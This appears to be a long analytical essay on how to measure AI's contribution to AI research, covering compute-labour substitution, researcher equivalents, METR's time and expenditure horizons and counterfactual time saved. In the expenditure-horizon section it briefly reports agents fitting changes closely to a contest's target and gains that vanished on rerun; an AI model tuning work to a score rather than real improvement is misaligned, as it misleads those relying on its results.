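Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine how easily compute can substitute for researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace some labour. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices across 27 company-years. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

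They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the best current models, because useful experiments may have to be that large and those models keep growing. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. With equal weights, ten times the labour would produce 4.6 times the research effort under the first estimate, and no more than before if the second is treated as zero.

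The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a unit of compute becomes half as expensive but a typical experiment needs ten times as much of it, the experiment costs five times what it did. Over the decade, the companies spent a larger share of their money on compute. If compute is the input, they bought more of something that was getting cheaper, as firms do when one input can replace another, but if the input is experiments, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't do without it.

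Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such a change, because it uses the number of large experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, and the assumption makes that number the same every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so the almost perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

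The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Because 0.89 is below 1, compute and labour would be mild complements instead of substitutes. The ceiling on research effort would still be very high, and tenfold labour would give about 2.9 times the research effort.

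Spending patterns are another argument against a low elasticity for raw compute. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, labour and compute start with equal weights, and compute per researcher rises a hundredfold. Another 1% of compute would then add only about 0.01% to research effort, and a sensible company would spend about a hundred times as much on people as on compute. AI companies have greatly increased their compute per researcher and still spend more on compute than on people. This is hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law unless experiments also had to grow, so the dispute is again about the size of experiments.

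Some sceptics of the bottleneck argue that a company whose researchers all thought ten times more slowly would surely make much slower progress, so it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of today's researchers. The coincidence is less strange than it sounds, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy so that neither sits idle. It is therefore natural to find them near the point where more of one alone helps much less. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, a tenth of the labour makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster.

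The crux is therefore whether small experiments can predict what happens at full scale. If a test at a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same chips. A fixed advantage like this wouldn't alter Whitfill and Wu's estimate, but AI that got steadily better at extrapolating from small tests would act like a growing supply of compute. However, Cunningham and colleagues point to work by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Small tests could miss such improvements. But researchers may have found methods that favour large scale simply because their companies were building ever larger models. If so, there may be methods that don't favour large scale that nobody has looked for.

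Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one that a company could run by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. The company could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but not much weaker evidence than 27 observations that rely on an assumed ratio.

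### Weighting labour by what it costs

The equal weights in the table are only for illustration. One way to estimate the real weights is to look at a company's spending. If the last million dollars spent on researchers added more to the research than the last million spent on chips, the company could get more research for the same money by moving a million from chips to researchers. A company that minimises its costs will keep shifting money until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to the research.

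At that point, if doubling every input would double research effort, 1% more of one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. This share is the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input, which differs from the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If so, 1% more effective labour produces about 0.33% more research effort.

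Anthropic's staff guessed that AI makes them about four times as productive. If that is right and everything else stays fixed, then with a labour share of one third and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1/(2/3 + 1/12), or about 1.3.

The original cost share only works for estimating the effect of small changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold rise in labour productivity reduces labour's weight from 33% to 11%, so another 1% of labour adds only about 0.11% to research effort. Multiplying a large productivity gain by the original share would badly overstate the result. The calculations above use the whole formula instead, but they assume an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

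The method also assumes that companies can buy what they want. If a company can't get enough chips, an extra chip may be worth far more to its research than it costs, and the share of spending on compute will understate how much compute matters. If managers choose badly, Cunningham and colleagues note, the shares still reflect what the company believes its inputs are worth. Those beliefs are useful to know, but they may be out of date because the technology changes every few months.

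Spending has also shifted since those figures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The computing power used to run trained models, including these agents, is called inference compute. It partly replaces labour and partly competes with experiments for the same chips. No company publishes the fraction of its research budget that goes to inference compute, so outsiders cannot yet calculate current weights.

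### When the work itself changes

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people rarely use a more powerful machine to do the same job. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on 1,024 processors. About 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives at most about 200 times the speed of one processor for a sequential share of 0.4%, but the team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

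The difference is that the scientists had made their simulations larger and more detailed. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and asked how long one processor would have needed for the same enlarged problem. If a fraction *s′* of the time on the parallel machine is sequential and there are *N* processors, the answer is

*scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N*

The two laws are consistent. Sequential work that takes 0.4% of the time on 1,024 processors would take only about 0.0004% of the time on one, and Amdahl's formula with that smaller fraction also gives a speedup of about 1,020. The scientists had changed how much parallel work they chose to do.

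AI can change a research team's work in a similar way. Suppose the example team uses its fast coding to build five versions of the training method instead of one. It tests them for a day on small models, then runs only the best one in full on the cluster. With AI, this takes 3 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 17 days, a day less than the original project. Without AI, the coding alone would take 30 days and the whole project 43. The speedup for the larger project is 2.5, above the smaller project's ceiling of 1.8.

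But if small runs don't give useful answers, each version needs its own five days on the cluster. Even if coding continues while earlier versions run, the project takes 33 days with AI and 42 without, a speedup of less than 1.3, which is lower than for the original project. Gustafson found that the sequential part of his simulations hardly grew as the problems got larger. That may not be true in AI research, because more ideas can mean more large runs.

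Another problem with the 2.5 is that, without AI, the team would have tested one version and moved on instead of spending 43 days on five. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of productivity that differ when people change what they do. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have chosen before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose now. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and it normally lies between the other two if people allocate their time well.

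In one of METR's examples, AI makes an engineer five times as fast at writing code changes but no faster at writing documents. The engineer produces 67% more on the old mix of tasks and 200% more on the new mix, while the value of the work rises by 124%. In the example project, the corresponding range for the speedup is 1.38 to 2.5. The true value within that range depends on how likely the other four versions were to turn out better than the first.

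METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham gives the example of a literature review that takes five minutes a day with an AI system and would take eight hours without one. Measured by the time the work would take without AI, this doubles the person's output, but few people would have given up a working day for the review. Such tasks have some value, but less than that of the time they would take without AI.

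Agents can also run out of useful things to try. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If agents can find 60% of the possible improvements to an algorithm, more agents will find those sooner, but the other 40% will remain for people or a more capable model. This limit differs from Amdahl's because the agents slow down even on the kind of work they are good at.

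The evidence for this limit dates from early 2026. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people had found a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) that saved 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. Cunningham and Shetty expected each new generation of models to get further, so these results don't show how far today's agents could get. They do suggest that doubling the number of agents would help much less than using better ones.

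### From more code to finished software

Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, estimates what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code means for a researcher's total output. The note is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, an elasticity of 1 implies that each researcher produces 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much research.

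Unusually, the choice of elasticity barely affects this figure, which is 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at 2. This is because Kwa starts from the amount of code, which reflects both how fast people write it and how much time they choose to spend on it. At 0.5, an eightfold rise in code means that AI makes coding 23 times as fast and people spend 17% of their time on it. At 2, it means that AI makes coding about five times as fast and people spend 83% of their time on it. An eightfold rise also rules out an elasticity of 0, because the amount of code could then never more than double.

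The assumption that researchers spent half their time coding matters much more. Kwa chose that share because people he asked found it reasonable. If the share was a third, the result falls from 2.8 to 2. The estimate also assumes that the code is as good, line for line, as what people wrote before. An earlier METR trial suggested that developers might write about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task with AI, though that figure was very uncertain. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets a range of about 1.8 to 2.1.

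The 2.8 figure is a multiplier on people's research labour, and research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With the same compute, 2.8 times the labour then gives about 1.8 times the research effort. If labour's exponent were the one-third cost share instead, the result would be 1.4 times.

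Ordinary software development can show how much extra code reaches the end of a project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, and compares developers who adopted the tools with similar developers who had not. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work interactively with a person, and agents that work on their own.

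With all three, developers made up to 180% more commits. MIT Sloan reports that they started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Quartz (2026) gives separate figures for conversational assistants, which led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. The 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines, close to Anthropic's eightfold figure.

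Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that follows coding, such as human review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which implies that even unlimited automation of coding would bring only a limited gain in finished software. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion for the economy as a whole. In their model, automation speeds up growth only slowly because output still depends on the tasks that improve least, which they call "weak links".

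These results don't automatically apply to AI companies. GitHub includes hobby projects and small tools, and Anthropic has strong reasons to remove delays in its review process. A count of releases also treats a minor repair and a major new version as equal, so it wouldn't show whether each release now contains more than it used to. Developers may also adopt an AI tool just as they start an ambitious project, and matching them with similar people can't fully remove that effect.

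The study's app data help show whether more releases mean more value. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. If releases had become much more valuable, people would probably have used the software more, though an app that saves its users time could also be worth more without being used more. An AI company could check this more directly by following a sample of code changes through review and experiments and counting how many end up in a trained model.

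## Measuring AI work in human-researcher equivalents

Another way to express AI's contribution is in human-researcher equivalents, the number of human researchers who would supply the same research labour as the AI systems in use. Headcounts are easier to picture than elasticities, and OpenAI's safety framework describes some of its capability levels in terms of assistants per researcher. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same labour. There are at least three reasonable definitions, and they can give estimates that differ several-fold for a single project.

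### Labour, headcount and price

Labour displaced is the human work that a project no longer needs because AI does it. AI cuts the human work in the example project from 17 person-days to 7, so it displaces 10 person-days. The project lasts 13 days, so the displaced labour equals 10/13, or 0.77, of a full-time researcher.

Matching headcount is the number of people the team would need to finish just as early without AI. With AI, the code and the evaluation set are both ready two days after the design. To match that without AI, the team needs three people for the six person-days of coding and two for the four person-days of evaluation work. Two people then share the analysis and finish it in a day. The project takes 3 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13 days, with five people at the peak instead of two, so AI is equivalent to three extra researchers.

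This number depends heavily on how well the work can be divided among people. If four people could share the analysis, they would finish it in half a day, and a team of four would be enough. If people could also share the design and the write-up, a team of three would be enough. But if one person has to write all the code, coding takes six days however large the team is, and the project takes 17 days even with two people on the analysis. No number of people can then match the team with AI, so the equivalent is undefined.

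Most software falls somewhere between these cases. Brooks's law, which the computer scientist Fred Brooks stated in 1975, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Growing a team from two people to five raises the number of pairs from one to ten.

The third measure, replacement price, is what the same work would cost if people did it. METR (2026) values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 10 person-days cost $12,000. But a team can rarely hire researchers for only two days. If it has to employ the three extra people for all 13 days, the price is $46,800.

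| Measure | Assumption | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Labour displaced | The team would do the same project without AI | 10 person-days, or 0.77 of a researcher |
| Matching headcount | At most two people share the analysis, and one does the design and write-up | 3 extra researchers |
| Matching headcount | All human work divides perfectly | 1 extra researcher |
| Matching headcount | One person must write all the code | Undefined |
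| Replacement price | The team pays people by the day | $12,000 |
| Replacement price | The team employs three extra people throughout | $46,800 |

Labour displaced is the natural measure for working out how many researchers a company still needs. Matching headcount takes the schedule into account but is much harder to estimate.

### Why copies are not colleagues

A company with enough chips can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. To count them as a thousand researchers, one has to assume that each does a researcher's work and that a thousand researchers achieve a thousand times as much as one. Economists usually doubt the second assumption even for people. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which

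*rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)*

*L* is research labour, *A* is the efficiency of current algorithms, and *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the algorithms get better. The exponent *λ* describes how much improvement increases when more labour is applied at the same time. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the improvement. An exponent below 1 makes sense if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which they may do even when they all have enough compute.

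Researcher equivalents depend heavily on *λ*, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research. Suppose AI doubles the research output of 100 people. To match that without AI, the company would need 200 people if *λ* is 1, 400 if it is 0.5, and 1,600 if it is 0.25. AI would then count as 100, 300 or 1,500 extra researchers, although the research output is the same in all three cases. A large number of researcher equivalents may therefore only reflect how little an extra person adds.

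How long a project takes also depends on whether AI makes each person faster or does the work of additional people. Commentary on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats these as separate measures, called serial and parallel labour acceleration. In the example project without AI, people who worked twice as fast would finish in 11.5 days. Twice as many people would need 13.5 days, if one person does the design and the write-up and at most two share the analysis. Both changes double the supply of labour, but adding people doesn't shorten work that can't be divided.

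Agents probably duplicate one another's work more than people do, because copies of a model have the same training and tend to produce the same ideas. In a test by METR, one agent produced about 650 versions of a training program, and most were new combinations of the same few settings. METR asks why, if an agent can beat a human on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. The second run gains less because the first has already found many of the improvements within the agent's reach, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. A company could try to reduce the overlap by using several models or giving each agent different instructions.

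A further problem is that the quality of work varies, even among humans. METR's test used a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The top 10 of the contest's 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup, about 25 times as much per person as the others on average. Some of that gap must come from differences in time spent, but "one researcher" is clearly not a fixed unit, so companies would at least have to state what kind of researcher they mean. Anthropic, for example, specified an entry-level researcher when it asked 18 people whether its Claude Mythos Preview model could replace one, given three months to improve the software around the model. Four thought it could.

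Cunningham and colleagues combine the quantity and quality of AI labour in one formula:

*N = K × C^γ*

*N* is the effective number of AI researchers, *K* is the inference compute that runs them, and *C* is the model's capability. The exponent *γ* sets how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and define *C* as *e* raised to the power of the index. On that scale, they put *γ* at about 0.15 to 0.3.

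Small differences within this range have a large effect. With each additional point on the index, the same compute supplies 16% more effective researchers at the low end and 35% more at the high end. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the same compute would supply between 11 and 122 times as many effective researchers as it did then. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of *γ* is out of date and comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

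The form of the equation may be a bigger problem than the exponent, because it implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. At a *γ* of 0.3, for example, 20 copies of a model equal one copy of a model that scores 10 points higher. But a note by METR (2026) on measures of ability gives reasons to think that new models achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have reached on any budget. If so, no number of copies of an old model would equal one copy of a new one.

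The formula also gives only relative numbers. It can show that *N* has doubled, but converting *N* into a number of human researchers requires at least one direct comparison with people. It also requires *K*, which AI companies don't publish.

### Agents, interns and dollars

According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time in August 2026. If they ran day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks. Anthropic has far fewer employees than that, so the agents can't have displaced that much of its employees' labour.

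The figure falls to about 25,000 if these agents, like those in Anthropic's workforce report, spend 80% of their time waiting for a person. Estimating how much labour they displace also requires knowing how much human work an hour of active agent time replaces. In the example project it replaces five hours, which would bring the total back to 126,000. If it replaces six minutes, the total is 2,500. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which is closer, and the agents do some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

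The number of actions gives a rough check on how busy the agents were. Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August. If nearly all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. Agents can read a file or edit a line in a few seconds, so many of them were probably waiting, either for people or for programs to finish. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday doesn't measure how many researchers the agents replaced either, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

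OpenAI has also described its progress with a job title. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition covers the kind of task the system can do but not the number of tasks, so a company running one such agent would meet it just as a company running ten thousand would.

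The comparison with an intern is fair in one respect, since both need a lot of help. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that agents need more steering on more complex tasks, so tasks of several days probably need more still. Any estimate of labour displaced has to subtract this supervision, as the example does by leaving half of each coding day to a person. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

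A less prominent part of OpenAI's report is better evidence of displaced labour because it covers specific work that people now spend less time on. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. OpenAI could estimate the displaced labour by adding up the hours people no longer spend on this work, although they would cover only a small part of its research.

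Spending on agents can be compared with the cost of a researcher, though it isn't necessarily the price of replacing one. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the member at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to a few people who are comfortable running many agents while most use them more hesitantly. The average must be at least $940 a day, because the top tenth use at least $7,000 and the next 40% at least $600. That minimum is 78% of the $1,200 a day that METR assumes for a junior researcher.

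But these figures are the price of the agents. The replacement price, which is what people would charge for the same work, could be ten times as high or a tenth as high. If each team paid for its agents out of a budget it could also spend on staff, the spending would at least suggest that the agents were worth what they cost. However, OpenAI values the inference at the prices it charges outside customers, which may differ a lot from its own costs, and researchers may not have to weigh those costs. "Researcher" here also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

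The trend is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a rise from around $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The agents may have done four times as much useful work, or researchers may have given similar work to a model that cost more to run.

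### Task length and amount of labour

METR's time horizons are the best-known comparison between AI systems and human working time, but people often misread them as an amount of labour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on a range of tasks and tested models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

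The estimated time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks can measure. The 16 hours are how long a person would need to do the work, and the model may need 20 minutes or several days. Anthropic describes this as a finding that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, which suggests instead that the figure is how long the model can keep working.

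In the example project, the analysis would take a person two days, or 16 working hours. If it resembles METR's tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete it alone about half the time, and the six-day coding task less often. The horizon therefore helps predict which tasks a team can hand over. It does not measure how many such tasks the team has, how many agents it runs or how much checking their work requires, so multiplying 30,000 agents by 16 hours does not give a meaningful number.

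Time horizons are also a poor way to follow the newest models. METR periodically updates *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but notes there that it may measure a model some time after its release and that it skips some models altogether.

### What people would charge for the same improvement

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure based on results, called the expenditure horizon. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR expects this crossover because agents' progress slows down sooner than people's.

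METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, with ten people achieving most of the gains.

METR first estimated the cost of the human labor behind a 1% improvement. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised its estimates because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

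METR then gave six models a starting program from March 2026, 32 processors and up to $10,000 each for running costs and experiments, and let them work alone for up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and $3,300. At METR's wage, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a junior researcher's time, whereas the human contributors had put in about 1,650 hours.

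The same run compares differently with human work at a larger budget. People would charge about $3,750 for a 1.5% improvement, so an agent that used its full $10,000 budget to achieve this would cost more than twice as much. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to run too many.

Adjusting for the quality of the agents' changes lowers the estimate again. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest worked only because the agents had fitted them very closely to the contest's target. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for training other models. If only the acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8 did about $2,250 of human work, or 15 hours.

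All these figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If people need $1,000 for a 1% improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. A tenfold increase in price raises the horizon 120-fold. At $1,000, GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8, with a horizon of $160.

The true cost of the human work may well be above $2,500. METR left out another 500 hours that one of the two contributors estimated spending on thinking and discussion over the year, across 18 records. That is about 28 hours a record, more than the average of 24 hours the contributors reported for the six records. Including this time would roughly double the cost of that contributor's work and make the agents look more valuable.

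The results are also already old. The Decoder notes that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. If later models improve enough, the measure will stop working, because an agent that beats people at every budget has no crossing point. The note on measures of ability suggests dividing the human cost of a given result by the agent's cost, which still works in that case, but only if people can reach the result at a known cost. If no team of people would reach it, the replacement price is undefined, as the matching headcount was for coding that nobody could divide.

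METR measured agents working alone on a problem with a clear score and quick, cheap tests. In practice, researchers direct agents, and the two together may do better than either alone. Much of AI research also has no score to improve, which makes it harder to decide what AI's work is equivalent to.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research of this kind. It gave them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers in print. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, which they were well placed to do because they had worked on the same questions.

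The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The agents did a good deal of an engineer's work if one counts the hours people would have needed to build the same software, but almost nothing if one counts what a research team would have paid for the findings.

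Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. The agents also had nobody to redirect them when they went wrong, whereas in a company they would. But the result suggests that a company should report separate equivalents for engineering and for choosing and answering research questions. A single total could include a thousand hours of competent engineering and hide that people still have to do nearly all of the other work.

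## Estimating the time AI saves against a world without it

A company needs the counterfactual time saved to tell when its research will finish, because it can't tell this from a headcount or a wage bill. The counterfactual time saved is the time the same work would have taken without AI minus the time it took with AI. In the example project, those times are 18 days and 13 days, so AI saves five days. A real team does a project only once, so it has to estimate one of the two times.

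### Two durations, only one observed

Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes. Each project has a duration with AI, *T(1)*, and a duration without it, *T(0)*, and

*time saved = T(0) − T(1)*

Nobody can observe how long the same project takes both with AI and without it. Repeating the work doesn't help, because the team already knows what went wrong the first time. If the team could never have done the work without AI, as participants in *Atria Dawn* said of a third of their tasks, then *T(0)*, the time the work would take without AI, is undefined.

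A randomised trial can estimate the average time AI saves across many tasks, but not the time it saves on a single project. The experimenters collect many tasks and randomly decide, for each one, whether people may use AI. Because this assignment doesn't depend on how hard a task is, the tasks in the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between the groups' average times estimates the average time saved. This works only if people follow the assignment, finish every task, and spend an amount of time on each task that doesn't depend on whether AI was allowed for another.

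The last condition fails when teams share a cluster. Suppose two teams each run the example project on one shared cluster. Without AI, they finish on days 18 and 23, because one has to wait for the other's run. If both have AI, they finish on days 13 and 18, so AI saves each of them five days. In a trial that gives AI to only one team, that team finishes on day 13 and the other on day 19, so AI appears to save six days. The extra day appears because the team with AI reaches the cluster first and delays the other team, which saves the company no time.

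### Labour, task time and elapsed time

The time AI saved in the example project can be measured as 10 person-days of labour, 8 days summed over the tasks, or 5 days of elapsed time.

| What is added up | Without AI | With AI | Saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 17 person-days | 7 person-days | 10 | 2.4 |
| Durations of the six tasks | 22 days | 14 days | 8 | 1.6 |
| Elapsed time of the project | 18 days | 13 days | 5 | 1.4 |

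The saving in labour is two days larger than the saving in task time because the agents work for two days in total, which counts towards task time but not labour. The saving in elapsed time is three days smaller than the saving in task time because coding happens partly at the same time as work on the evaluation set.

The sum over tasks is of little use for deciding how many people to hire or when to release a model, but people can easily mistake it for one of the other measures because it's what they get when they time tasks separately and add up the savings. Individual team members could truthfully give much larger numbers. For example, whoever wrote the code used to spend six days on it and now spends half a day, a twelvefold gain.

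For a whole company, "the same work" is harder to define. The 10 person-days that AI frees go into other projects, which may finish sooner or may not have existed otherwise. A company without AI might also have hired more people. It then makes more sense to estimate how long the company would have needed without AI to achieve something equally valuable, although this requires a judgment about what counts as equal.

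### Without which AI?

The time saved also depends on the baseline that AI-assisted work is compared with. Suppose that with last year's agents, the example team would have needed three days for the code, three for the evaluation set and two for the analysis. The project would have taken 15 days. This year's AI therefore saves five days compared with no AI and two days compared with last year's. The speedups multiply, so a speedup of 1.2 from last year's agents and 1.15 from the improvement since then give a total of 1.38.

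Finding out whether AI research is accelerating requires a comparison with last year, while finding out what a company would lose by switching its agents off requires a comparison with no AI. The published figures for Anthropic use different baselines, so they would differ even if they all measured the same thing. The baseline is 2024 for merged code, no AI for the staff's guess about their output, and one year earlier for METR's estimate of the pace of development.

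A comparison with 2024 practice can draw on the company's records from that year. But the company has also hired people, bought chips and rewritten its tools since then, and a before-and-after comparison wrongly includes the effects of those changes in AI's contribution.

"No AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a company suddenly loses its agents or that it never had them. After a sudden loss, people who hadn't written code by hand for months would be slow at first, and their team may have arranged its work around agents. A developer in one of METR's trials compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A company that had never had agents would have kept its old skills and perhaps built other tools, so AI would look more valuable when measured against a sudden loss than against a world that never had it.

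### Old work and new work

Even with a fixed baseline, the gain depends on which work one counts. Suppose a researcher works ten hours a day and spends half of them coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The same work now takes half an hour of coding plus five hours of everything else, or 5.5 hours, so the gain for the whole day is 10/5.5, or about 1.82 times.

But the researcher still works ten hours a day. Suppose two of those hours now go to coding and eight to other work. AI makes coding ten times as fast, as in the previous calculation, so the coding would have taken 20 hours by hand. The whole day's work would then have taken 28 hours without AI, a gain of 2.8 times.

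The gain in the value of the work normally lies between these figures, as METR's examples showed. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift*. With AI, the researcher could do 1.82 times the old day's work in ten hours, so if they choose to do something else, the new day must be worth at least as much. Without AI, the researcher could do everything in the new day in 28 hours. They might find a better use for those hours, since coding by hand is slow, so they need at most 28 hours to match the new day's value.

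The proof assumes that doing 1.82 times as much of everything is worth 1.82 times as much. It also assumes that people make good choices about how to spend their time. METR points out that they base these choices on how much they think AI helps, and if they are badly wrong, the value can fall outside the range.

Where the value lies within the range depends on how easily one kind of work replaces another. Cunningham gives a formula that uses the elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

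*gain in value = ((1 − s) + s·β^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))*

*s* is the share of time that people spent on the accelerated work before AI, and *β* is how many times faster AI makes that work. In the example, *s* is 0.5 and *β* is 10. If the elasticity is constant, a fall from five hours of coding to two implies that *σ* is about 0.4 and that value rises by a factor of 2.2. If the researcher had kept coding for five hours a day, *σ* would be 1, value would rise by a factor of 3.2, and the new day's work would have taken 5.5 times as long by hand.

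Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the time savings are this large. A better estimate would use data on how much coding people chose to do at each speed in between. AI companies may be able to get this data, because their agents got faster with each new model. If a company recorded how its researchers spent their time after each release, it could estimate the value of each speedup separately.

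### Work that only happens because of AI

A figure based on new work has no upper limit, because it counts Cadillac tasks, such as the daily literature review, at the full time they would take by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building small apps for private use once a model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also made building apps easier, but not enough to make it worth the trouble. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that he didn't value them much, yet each one would now count as months of saved work.

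In a similar case at Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic reports that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years for the job. Four years is about 1,000 working days, as much as a team of 50 works in a month. If such a team counted those four years as time saved, this one job would double the team's apparent output for April.

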